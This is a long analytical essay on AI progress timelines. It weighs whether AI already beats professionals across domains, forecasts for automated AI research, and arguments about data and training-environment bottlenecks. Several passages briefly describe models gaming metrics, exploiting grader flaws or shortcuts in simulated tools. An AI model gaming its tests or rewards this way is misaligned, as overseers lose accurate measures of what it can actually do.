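| Domain | Best AI result | Compared with a typical professional | Compared with the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; the Navier–Stokes solution | Far ahead on set problems | Ahead on some unsolved problems |
| Forecasting | First and second in the Metaculus Cup | Ahead | About level |
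| Programming | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | No human score | No human score |
| Short office tasks | Close to human parity in 2025 | Probably ahead by now | Unknown |
| Freelance projects | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Close, possibly level | Behind |

### The case that the threshold is behind us

On a fairly natural reading of the definition, T1 has already passed, because AI outperforms typical professionals in mathematics and forecasting, and very probably in short office tasks too.

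In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that AI might already have been ahead of any individual for years. One person can learn only a few fields and can't copy skills from somebody else's head, but a single AI agent could contain many specialised programs and choose the right one for each problem. Existing programs could already translate between hundreds of languages and win most games, so he reasoned that an agent combining them would outperform any person on average over all possible problems.

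That average is weak support for the claim because most possible problems interest nobody, and Yampolskiy himself calls the conclusion somewhat controversial. His point about combining programs is better. If tools such as chess engines count as part of the system, T1 is certainly in the past, but the date is less interesting because it marks when somebody connected the programs.

If special-purpose tools are excluded, the case depends on whether the same model performs well across the domains in the table. Astra is stronger in mathematics but scores only half as high as Fable 5.2 on freelance projects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar split with the previous version of Fable, which beat Astra on Epoch AI's software index (167 to 164) although Astra led overall. Fable 5.2 is probably the better cross-domain candidate because it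 leads on both FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5 had already reached 90.2% on Tier 4. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing.

### The case that even GPT-6 is narrow

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, described GPT-6 on 24 November as "narrow intelligence". He said it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects superintelligence by 2030, but thinks current systems are worse than humans at almost everything. In his view, people who conclude that GPT-6 could automate all office work don't understand what automating a job involves. He estimates that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of that.

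Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them less productive. The Remote Labor Index includes video projects, but they are self-contained, so they don't address his argument. A video editor who works for Patel every week learns which jokes he likes to cut and remembers that he hated last month's opening titles. An editor who had to start again from a written brief each morning would be much less useful, even if every video met a professional standard.

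Patel's description also fits the unevenness of current systems. Astra scores 97.6% on research-level mathematics but about 21% on freelance work, some of which a competent person could finish in a day. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave simpler examples in February. AI had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Newer models may well have fixed some of these weaknesses, since AI has repeatedly become good at things it could barely do a few years before. Difficulty recovering from errors is the most serious weakness for employers, because workers in ordinary jobs have many chances to make a small mistake and build on it.

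However, Patel's claim is compatible with T1 having passed, because a system could be worse than people at 95% of jobs and still beat them in five domains. He and the people who think T1 has passed disagree mainly about what counts as a domain. For example, AI may be close to professional standard if video editing means producing a good video from a brief, but Patel is probably right that it still falls short if video editing means working as someone's video editor.

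### How the standard changes the answer

The answer depends most on whether AI is compared with humans on tests or on whole jobs. No published result shows an AI system outperforming people at a complete job in any of the five domains. Even in mathematics, the job includes choosing problems worth solving, supervising students and explaining results to colleagues. If T1 requires beating humans at whole jobs, it hasn't demonstrably arrived, whatever the benchmark results.

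If test results are enough, the answer depends on which people the system has to beat. It has beaten typical professionals in at least two domains and probably three. Against the best people, it has a clear lead only on some mathematics problems and is tied in forecasting. A strict reader could therefore accept all the results and still put T1 slightly in the future, because one clear lead and one tie don't amount to several domains. That position would soon be hard to defend if forecasting bots kept improving at close to their recent rate.

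The lead in mathematics does not depend on counting thousands of agents as one system. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for a person with a full-time job, so a fair opponent for them would be a large research institute rather than one mathematician. But the Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős results came from individual attempts with fixed limits, and two of those attempts settled problems that no mathematician had solved. A rule that allowed only one agent at a time would exclude the Navier–Stokes result but not these. The tie in forecasting would need a new test under that rule, because it came from pooling ten bots.

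On balance, T1 passed in 2026 if AI has to beat a typical professional at well-defined tasks, but it has not yet passed if AI has to beat one at a whole job. The first standard fits the definition of cross-domain AI better, because a domain is a field of tasks, not an occupation. The second better indicates how many people AI could replace.

### A few domains may be enough to matter

Yampolskiy also argued that an AI needs superiority in only a few strategic domains to be dangerous, so the number of domains is the wrong thing to worry about. A system that could break into almost any computer would be a much bigger concern than one that could edit video, draw floor plans and tidy up spreadsheets, even though the second covers more fields.

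Computer security is the obvious example. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions on work in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. Both companies clearly treat ability in computer security as important well before AI can do most jobs, though neither fact shows how the models compare with the best human hackers.

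Yampolskiy may underestimate how much a strategic domain draws on ordinary abilities. A long attack on a well-defended network requires patience, a sense of what the defenders have noticed and the ability to recover from mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe AI as weak in similar areas. However, human attackers could supply these abilities themselves and leave the hardest technical steps to the AI, so this objection only partly answers him.

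He added that once AI can learn a domain, it quickly goes from worse than humans to better. Recent results mostly fit this pattern. Forecasting bots closed a 20-point gap in a year, and Tier 4 went from having almost none of its problems solved to almost all in fourteen months. AI has improved almost as fast at freelance work, but it hasn't yet clearly passed the human level there, and the remaining projects may be harder.

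### What would end the dispute

Researchers could resolve part of the disagreement cheaply by paying a second group of freelancers to do the Remote Labor Index projects and having the usual evaluators compare the results with the original work. If the new freelancers passed on 35% of the projects, Fable 5.2 would already be better than a typical freelancer at self-contained work, but if they passed on 80%, it would be far behind. Results for each category would also help, because Fable 5.2's average of 41.3% could hide a large lead in data analysis and almost no success in animation.

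Testing Patel's objection would take a longer trial. One model, with the same weights and harness throughout, could work remotely for real clients for six months in three or four unrelated jobs, including video editing. Experienced professionals would do the same jobs for similar clients, and no client would know whether they had hired a person or a machine. Clients could change their minds, ask for revisions and complain that they had already explained something. If, in every job, clients were more willing at the end to rehire the model than the professionals, it would be very hard to keep calling the model narrow. If the model started well but clients grew tired of repeating themselves, Patel would have been right about what is missing.

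## The view that automated AI research makes the interval short

The shortest forecasts of the interval depend on AI doing the research that leads to T2. Most people who expect a short interval acknowledge that current systems need much more practice than people do and keep little of what they learn while in use. But they see these as ordinary research problems. They argue that AI will soon do AI research better and faster than people can, and that work that would have taken human researchers many years could then take one or two.

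### From automated coding to mastery of any field

The AI Futures Project has worked out this argument in the most detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the simulation behind the group's forecasts. The simulation starts with a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of a leading AI company's programmers. Using 5% of the company's computing power, it would get as much coding done alone as the programmers would without AI.

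Automated coding can speed up research only so much, because researchers find out what works by training models and measuring the results, and a company can't increase its computing power as quickly as its supply of code. Once code is plentiful, progress depends mostly on choosing the right experiments, so the next milestone, the SAR, requires research taste. The SAR follows the Automated Coder quickly if the coder already has good taste, that taste improves fast, and a shortage of computing power doesn't delay experiments too much.

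When AI does all the research, each improvement also produces a better researcher. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of training computation. Let R be research effort, which is research taste multiplied by the rate of running experiments. The simulation uses

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R,

where β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose the rate of experiments stays fixed while taste grows in proportion to S^m. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and software-only acceleration follows. If m is smaller, progress slows down unless the company adds computing power.

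In the December 2025 simulation, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last when only taste improved, under the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of his simulations, and growing computing power helped in the rest. Lifland himself estimated a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three. His estimates were higher than the simulation's, partly because AI might also automate the design and manufacture of chips.

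The simulation does not separately model the weaknesses that matter most for T2. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, discussed them in the same post. He was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, since researchers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He took only data efficiency and continual learning seriously. He thought AI might reach human level in either within a few years, but that progress so far might also have covered only a small fraction of the distance.

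Kokotajlo doubted that automating research had to wait for better data efficiency or continual learning. A company could make up for poor data efficiency by pooling the experience of every copy of its agents in use. It could make up for the lack of continual learning by giving agents enormous files of notes, updating their weights regularly and quickly building new training environments. He thought these substitutes might be good enough for AI research, and he expected the automated researchers to find real solutions soon after research sped up.

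Some of these substitutes could also bring T2 closer directly. An AI that built its own training environments could master the week-old board game even if it learned no more efficiently than today's models. For domains it can't simulate, such as the insurer's new claims, the argument depends on the automated researchers inventing a better learner.

### The AI Futures Project's 2026 dates

The group's forecasts changed a lot within a year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a SAR was 2031. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the group expected. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.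 Lifland was also much less certain than Kokotajlo, giving a 10% chance to a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance to one after October 2070.

The August forecasts relied most on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If u is the uplift and its excess over 1 doubles every d months, then after t months

u(t) − 1 = (u(0) − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder arrives in May 2028. In the full simulation, the doubling time also shrinks as AI takes over more of the work, which probably explains why his final median was six months earlier.

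The group also estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and, separately, the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But each requires a judgement about what level of uplift, task length or revenue would mark the Automated Coder's arrival.

In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates again on the 10th. They took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The group then forecast the SAR in several ways.

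| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI progress continues at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work keep rising exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic keeps handing tasks to AI at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of ability | Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
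| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software-only acceleration occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered simulation | Only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

Uplift per point gives two dates for the SAR, depending on whether AI was already helping much a year earlier. If it was, as staff report, the SAR comes in December 2027. If almost all the help arrived in the past twelve months, the trend is steeper and the SAR comes in July.

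The methods that extend trends in research taste, labour uplift or automation levels are deliberately cautious, because they leave out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research. The filtered simulation includes that acceleration and usually starts from a higher level of research taste, so its date is earlier. Its date becomes later if the simulated histories must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the fast histories.

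All the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown, beginning with an industry-wide pause, so they hope their dates turn out to be wrong.

If TED-AI counts as T2 and T1 passed in 2026, the second forecast gives a 35–65% chance that the interval will last less than two years. It also implies that the last part of the chain would be very quick. A TED-AI can also do AI research, so it can hardly arrive before a SAR. Even the most cautious member of the group must therefore think that if a SAR arrives in 2027, there is at least a 35% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year.

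The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on what Anthropic's staff said about their own work, and METR's report was the biggest reason for the change in the dates. The filtered simulation also links its settings, so if AI speeds up research early, progress after the SAR tends to be fast too. Keeping only the histories with a large early speed-up therefore shortens the later stages without any new evidence about them. Kokotajlo had written in December that he wasn't sure this link was correct.

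Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that a company with a SAR would quickly get to TED-AI, because it would use the SAR to build better systems. He is less sure about the year. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view in a different way. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

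The speed of progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved Navier–Stokes. He agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that AI has mostly proved results and has shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. But he thinks this weakness matters much less in AI research than in mathematics.

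Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept such as the group can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company wants a training recipe that produces a better or cheaper model, and it can use the recipe even if nobody knows why it works. Patel argues that the last decade and a half of AI progress needed little new theory. An AI that tried thousands of modest ideas and combined findings from neighbouring fields would be very useful to the company, and AI has been especially good at this kind of work in mathematics.

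His example is the transformer, which dates from 2017. Many researchers already knew about attention, a technique that helps a network pass information across a long text and makes it easier to train on many chips at once. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field lost two years because nobody combined the ideas that were already available, and a tireless machine might have combined them sooner.

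The example makes the search look easier than it was, because it starts from a combination that worked. Researchers in 2015 had many other promising combinations, most of which would presumably have failed, and they would have had to pay for an experiment to test each one. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply and with certainty, but a new training recipe may look good in a small model and fail in a large one, and testing it at full size could take weeks and cost millions of dollars. AI research is probably easier to automate than most sciences, but it is less like pure mathematics than Patel suggests.

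To extend his argument from AI research to all other domains, Patel compares GPT-3 with GPT-6 in his later replies to critics. He considers both narrow, yet GPT-6 is far better at almost everything. He expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year. Systems as general as people would then exist within a year of a system such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, and would soon become better than people at everything.

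But Patel himself says that the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 left models without basic learning abilities. Another step of the same size could make models much better at mathematics and coding without giving them these abilities. His forecast holds only if the next step is different in kind, perhaps because automated researchers could try many more new approaches to learning than people have had time for.

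### Why skill at research might spread

The AI Futures Project had made a similar inference in April 2025 in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its supporting material argued that much of an AI's skill at AI research would carry over to other fields, so a system that was extremely good at research wouldn't need to become much more capable to work in all of them. A reader of Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), which examined the scenario's main assumptions, commented that this step had surprisingly little argument behind it for something so important. Lifland agreed that the group hadn't justified it thoroughly, saying they hadn't got round to it, and gave two reasons for believing it.

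One reason is that long projects in different fields require many of the same skills. An AI researcher has to plan months of work, notice when an approach is failing, recover from mistakes and work from vague instructions. A system that did all this better than people, in a wide range of situations, should be able to apply those skills to a legal case or a building project. It would also have overcome one of the most serious weaknesses of current systems, which is that they have trouble recovering from basic errors. But an excellent research manager who joined the insurer would still know nothing about its new kind of claim.

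Lifland's other reason addresses that gap in knowledge. Once AI systems have superhuman data efficiency, he argued, they can learn what they need to know about a new field very quickly. Such a system might learn as much from thirty disputed claims as a human adjuster learns from three hundred. It would almost be a dynamic-domain AI by definition, so the conclusion follows, but the argument assumes the ability that is in dispute. Automated researchers would still have to discover how to make AI that efficient, and skill at research doesn't guarantee that they would discover it soon.

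A SAR might also have skills beyond AI research. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that it would have to beat humans at "basically everything except vision", though he later softened this to being competitive with the best human experts. Lifland made a related argument about programming. A coding project that takes a person months has vague goals and many intermediate steps that no automatic test can grade, so an AI that can finish one must have learned to do a lot of fuzzy work. He therefore expected AI to automate coding not long before it automated other fuzzy skills.

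If they are right, the step from a SAR to TED-AI is short, but only because most of the difficulty comes earlier, as Newman pointed out in his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. Developers would have to build something close to superhuman at everything without a SAR to help them. The interval starts at T1, not at the SAR, so a delay between T1 and the SAR lengthens it as much as a delay afterward. If a very general SAR arrived in 2035 and became a TED-AI a month later, the interval would still be about nine years.

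Newman also asked whether a SAR would have to be a superb creative writer to improve the creative writing of future models. Greenblatt thought not, since human AI researchers don't have to be great writers either, and the internet already has a vast amount of writing for models to learn from. This is a good answer for creative writing, but for a trade that began last month, someone would first have to collect the data. Lifland said data collection should be treated separately, and the group left it out of its measure of how much AI speeds up research.

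### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose T1 was in autumn 2026 and a SAR arrives a year later, as most of the extrapolations suggest. Suppose also that getting from the SAR to a dynamic-domain AI takes as much progress as getting from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. Finally, suppose the SAR makes research three times as fast at first, and the speed doubles after every two years' worth of progress.

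| Stage | Time at the ordinary pace | Research speed | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 to SAR | 12 months | Ordinary | 12 months |
| First third of the remaining progress | 24 months | 3 times | 8 months |
| Second third | 24 months | 6 times | 4 months |
| Final third | 24 months | 12 times | 2 months |
| **Whole interval** | **84 months** | | **26 months** |

T2 would then come near the end of 2028. Patel's version, with six years of progress in one year, gives almost the same interval, 24 months. If the speed stayed at three times the ordinary pace instead of doubling, the interval would be 36 months, which is still short.

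The result changes much more if faster research can't speed up all of the work. Suppose the final third consists mostly of waiting for experience from outside the laboratory, such as appeals against the insurer's decisions. It would then take 24 months instead of two, and the interval would be four years. Even if the rest of the work after the SAR took no time, the interval would still be three years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step limits the total gain.

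### Whether anyone can measure general progress

In a reply on X to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu thought he had skipped the hardest part of the problem. An AI can improve a score only after somebody has defined it, and models learn to exploit any flaw in the definition. Good metrics also need data and training environments. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into formal targets that a model can pursue without gaming them, and Patel had assumed that AI would do this work.

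Patel answered that researchers already have several measures of general ability that are hard to fake. One is how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. Others are how many open mathematical problems it can solve, how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

He added that better learning methods tend to help far outside the field they came from. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Developers first built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for school mathematics and simple coding. These models are now useful in many other fields. If this pattern continues, progress on a narrow, easily checked task can still produce a more general system.

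Patel cited a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, using perhaps $100,000 of computing. They compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data improved pretraining more than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so automated researchers presumably could too.

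Patel's reply is strong on learning methods, where the history supports him, but it only partly answers Wu on metrics. Predicting unseen text is hard to fake, but it mostly measures what a model absorbed in training, not how well it learns afterwards. The test with an unfamiliar video game is much closer to T2. Yet a company that wanted a high score could train its model on a hundred thousand invented games, until any new game resembled ones it had already seen. The score would then be genuine for games, but it would be little guide to how well the model could learn to handle insurance claims, which is the sort of problem Wu had in mind.

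The study of training data has a similar gap, because it covers only pretraining and Wu also asked about training environments. A researcher can filter out badly written web pages without knowing anything about insurance, but building a realistic simulation of disputed insurance claims requires knowing how claimants, doctors and judges behave. A new kind of claim may also lead them to behave in ways nobody has seen before.

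### The weakest link

There is evidence for the early steps in the argument. AI is already good at coding and improving quickly, and METR's report is direct evidence that it speeds up research. AI also shows early signs of acquiring research taste. Halstead mentioned in the AI Futures Project's August update that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, though only on tasks with checkable answers. A SAR in 2027 or 2028 is therefore a reasonable forecast, even if the project's dates prove somewhat early.

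The link from a SAR to TED-AI has the least support. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that it is also where people with short and long forecasts most disagree. Sceptics usually say that a SAR would get stuck on something outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives these sceptics no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds it plausible that fuzzy tasks could hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about the question enough to take a side.

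The AI Futures Project calls its own translation from research ability to general ability "very rough" in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which confirms that the link is weak. Each forecaster chooses the distance from a SAR to TED-AI, measured in multiples of the skill gap between a typical researcher and a top one. No system has become a SAR yet, so any number is a guess, and a high one could by itself stretch the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

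The group has also allowed for some delays in this part of the chain. In August it changed the simulation so that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast progress less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, to allow for unforeseen obstacles. The simulation still assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland suspects that modeling data more fully would push his dates back a little.

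The argument is fairly convincing for new domains that an AI can simulate, because current methods might be enough once AI can run the whole process itself. For trades where feedback is slow and expensive, the argument depends on a breakthrough in data efficiency or continual learning, and forecasters have no trend to extend for either. In December 2025, Kokotajlo made the useful suggestion of measuring how quickly AI systems improve as they spend longer on a task, whether newer models improve faster, and how far they still are from the human rate. He said the answer could change his forecast a great deal in either direction.

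## The view that each new domain needs its own practice and data

Automated researchers might invent a much better learner, but it would still need something to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most kinds of work AI companies lack the necessary material, and can get it only by putting AI to work in the real economy, slowly and at great expense. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he expects an AI improving itself inside a data centre to score ever higher on tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to represent. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If he is right, many years could separate T1 from T2.

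### Practice and missing records

Reed observes that current models have uneven abilities. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. He thinks this is because models get good at whatever training lets them practise, and he sees little sign of a single general intelligence that raises every skill together. He expects the unevenness to last, since automating AI research wouldn't change how models gain skills.

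Reed then argues that the records a model would need for practice don't exist for most jobs. Plenty has been written about negotiation, for example, but very little of it shows what negotiators did at each step and how it turned out. He compares this with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. There is a lot of strategy advice online for the tabletop game Dominion, and Claude can write convincingly about the game but doesn't play it very well, because its training rewarded advice that looked good and never rewarded winning.

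Code is the main exception. A program is text, so public repositories contain the work itself as well as discussion of it, and a computer can run the program to check whether it works. AI companies also write a lot of software, so they can watch their models do real work without finding an outside customer. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is in that position now. Code is still only a partial exception, because repositories rarely include the customer conversations that led to a change.

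Reed answers the objection that a more data-efficient learner would need fewer records by arguing that efficiency can't help where there are no data. A system a thousand times as efficient as a current model could learn as much from ten examples as the current model learns from ten thousand, but it would still need some examples.

A system has no examples from the new domain before it starts work, but it soon gets some to learn from. The insurer's first disputed claim is one, and human claims handlers also start with none. T2 allows a system some experience of the new domain, so missing records delay T2 only if the system can't learn enough on the job.

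### Why simulation might not fill the gap

A company could try to create the missing experience artificially, but Reed doubts that it could tell whether the practice was working. He points to SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept, so a company can raise its score without producing much more usable code. Cognition's newer FrontierCode test addresses this by grading changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. But people noticed the flaw in SWE-bench because they could compare the scores with real maintainers' decisions. An isolated laboratory teaching a model to win elections would have no voters to check its scores against.

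Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows how many customers will buy a new kind of insurance at a given price until an insurer offers it, and the customers may not know either. Reed associates this idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises had it earlier. He also gives the example of playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is usually worthless after five minutes because the other players don't behave as he expected.

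Running a company poses a similar problem. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Narayanan points out that success in business means having an edge over competitors. If an AI runs companies well, competitors can use copies of it too, and the standard rises. A model trained to meet last year's standard would be prepared for a job that had changed.

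The market argument is persuasive for pricing, sales and politics, but it covers only part of what people do. Protein design depends on chemistry, and the week-old board game has fixed rules even if its players are unpredictable. People entering a new market, too, lack information the market hasn't yet produced. An AI that learned from the same customers a little faster than its human competitors would outperform them, even though neither could have prepared.

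### How companies build training environments

Reed's best evidence that models need practice is the way AI companies now train them. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training environments. An environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it has an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

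Mechanize, a company that sells environments to leading AI developers, describes the process in *What working at Mechanize is like*. One engineer is responsible for each task, which usually takes about a week to build. (Reed gives a week as the time for a whole environment.) The engineer looks for something that current coding agents do badly and designs a task around it. The engineer then writes a grader, which usually combines automatic tests with a list of points for another AI to check.

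The engineer spends most of the week finding faults in the grader, and also studies many attempts by leading models to make sure they fail for a good reason. Mechanize likes a task that catches a model settling an important ambiguity by itself when it should have asked a colleague. It doesn't want a task that fails a model for not guessing a name nobody told it.

Reed concludes that companies are building superintelligence one patch at a time. If reinforcement learning generalised widely, he argues, they would have demonstrated it by now and wouldn't need so many patches. Patel held a similar view in June 2026. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he wrote that each skill needed at least hundreds of human experts to produce examples and grading criteria, and mentioned job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. Reed cited him as an ally. Six months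 later, Patel announced that he now expected automated research to bring rapid progress in every field.

Mechanize's account also contains some evidence against Reed's view. New employees usually underestimate current agents, so Mechanize advises them to make their first idea for a task ten times harder. Agents had presumably never practised most of these too-easy tasks in exactly that form, so they must have generalised at least within software engineering. Mechanize also uses AI to do part of the task creation and expects to automate more of it.

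Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* and says he thinks it is a mistake to ask which skills companies will have data for, because nobody had examples of an AI doing everything AI can do now. Models must have put many of their abilities together from simpler ones. But this doesn't show how far they can go beyond their training. Cotra points out that outsiders can't easily measure that, because companies don't disclose what they trained their models on.

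Environments outside software are often harder to build well. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too full of bugs to be useful. Latent Space describes simulated tools with a button that the real tool lacks, so the model learns a shortcut that fails in use. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for testing AI security, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that top specialists are also scarce. But Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a legal environment that lawyers from leading firms helped to build, and reports large gains from modest computing power. The speaker sells such environments, so his results may be better than average.

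A model also needs a little skill before it can learn from practice. The training procedure compares better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. A model that already understands contracts and medical evidence might well settle a few of the insurer's new claims correctly and improve from there, but in a truly unfamiliar domain the first success could take a very long time.

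### Skills that nobody writes down

David Hugh-Jones makes a related argument in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Wyclif's Dust. He thinks neural networks can probably learn to do anything people can, and that the hard part is training them. He borrows the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which they show only in practice. Plumbing manuals contain explicit knowledge, but reading more of them won't teach someone the tacit knowledge of a plumber who can feel that a joint is about to leak.

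Hugh-Jones accepts that a model can pick up some tacit knowledge from text, such as the unspoken culture of an internet forum. But he thinks text misses much of it, and that nobody knows how well such knowledge carries over from one job to another. He asks whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would be enough in Bristol, or whether a trader could move easily between two hedge funds with different methods. People spend years specialising, so he expects AI to need something similar and to master fields "one by one".

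This argument has less to do with T2 than it seems, because the slow progress from field to field that Hugh-Jones describes could happen mostly after T2. He distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. A cognitive AGI that spent two years learning town planning, and ended up better than people with the same experience, would already be a dynamic-domain AI, though one allowed a generous amount of experience. Progress could also be faster than the human comparison suggests, because a developer can copy a trained AI planner to every town hall in the country, and each copy would have to learn only what is different about its town.

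### What the Patel–Han study measured

Reed doubts that data efficiency has improved much so far. He relies partly on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that most of the gains credited to better algorithms came from better data. Millidge did see signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of the progress in AI software.

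Patel and Jerry Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the network's design and training settings. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last was that of OLMo-2, an open model. The first collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the last was a much larger and more carefully filtered selection from the web.

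They trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections, using five computing budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, and scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They measured each improvement by how much computing it saved:

M = C_old / C_new,

where C_old and C_new are the amounts of computing that the old and new versions need for the same score. At the largest budget, M was 12.0 for the change in data and 3.7 for the change in recipe. This works out at 1.51 a year for data and 1.24 for recipes.

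The study describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, the computing they save seems to overlap. Changing both together reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying their separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44.

The results may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps it more. Many recipe changes were also meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't show. The study leaves out reinforcement learning, text written by experts and synthetic text, which models generate for training. Patel later said that the study ran to 2026 and gave synthetic data part of the credit, but the published version covers neither.

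The filtering methods support Patel's point that researchers can improve data without expertise in other fields. One method trains a program to predict which web pages will raise a model's score. Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could also compare collections of text by experiment, which is a good argument against the view that better data always requires more experts.

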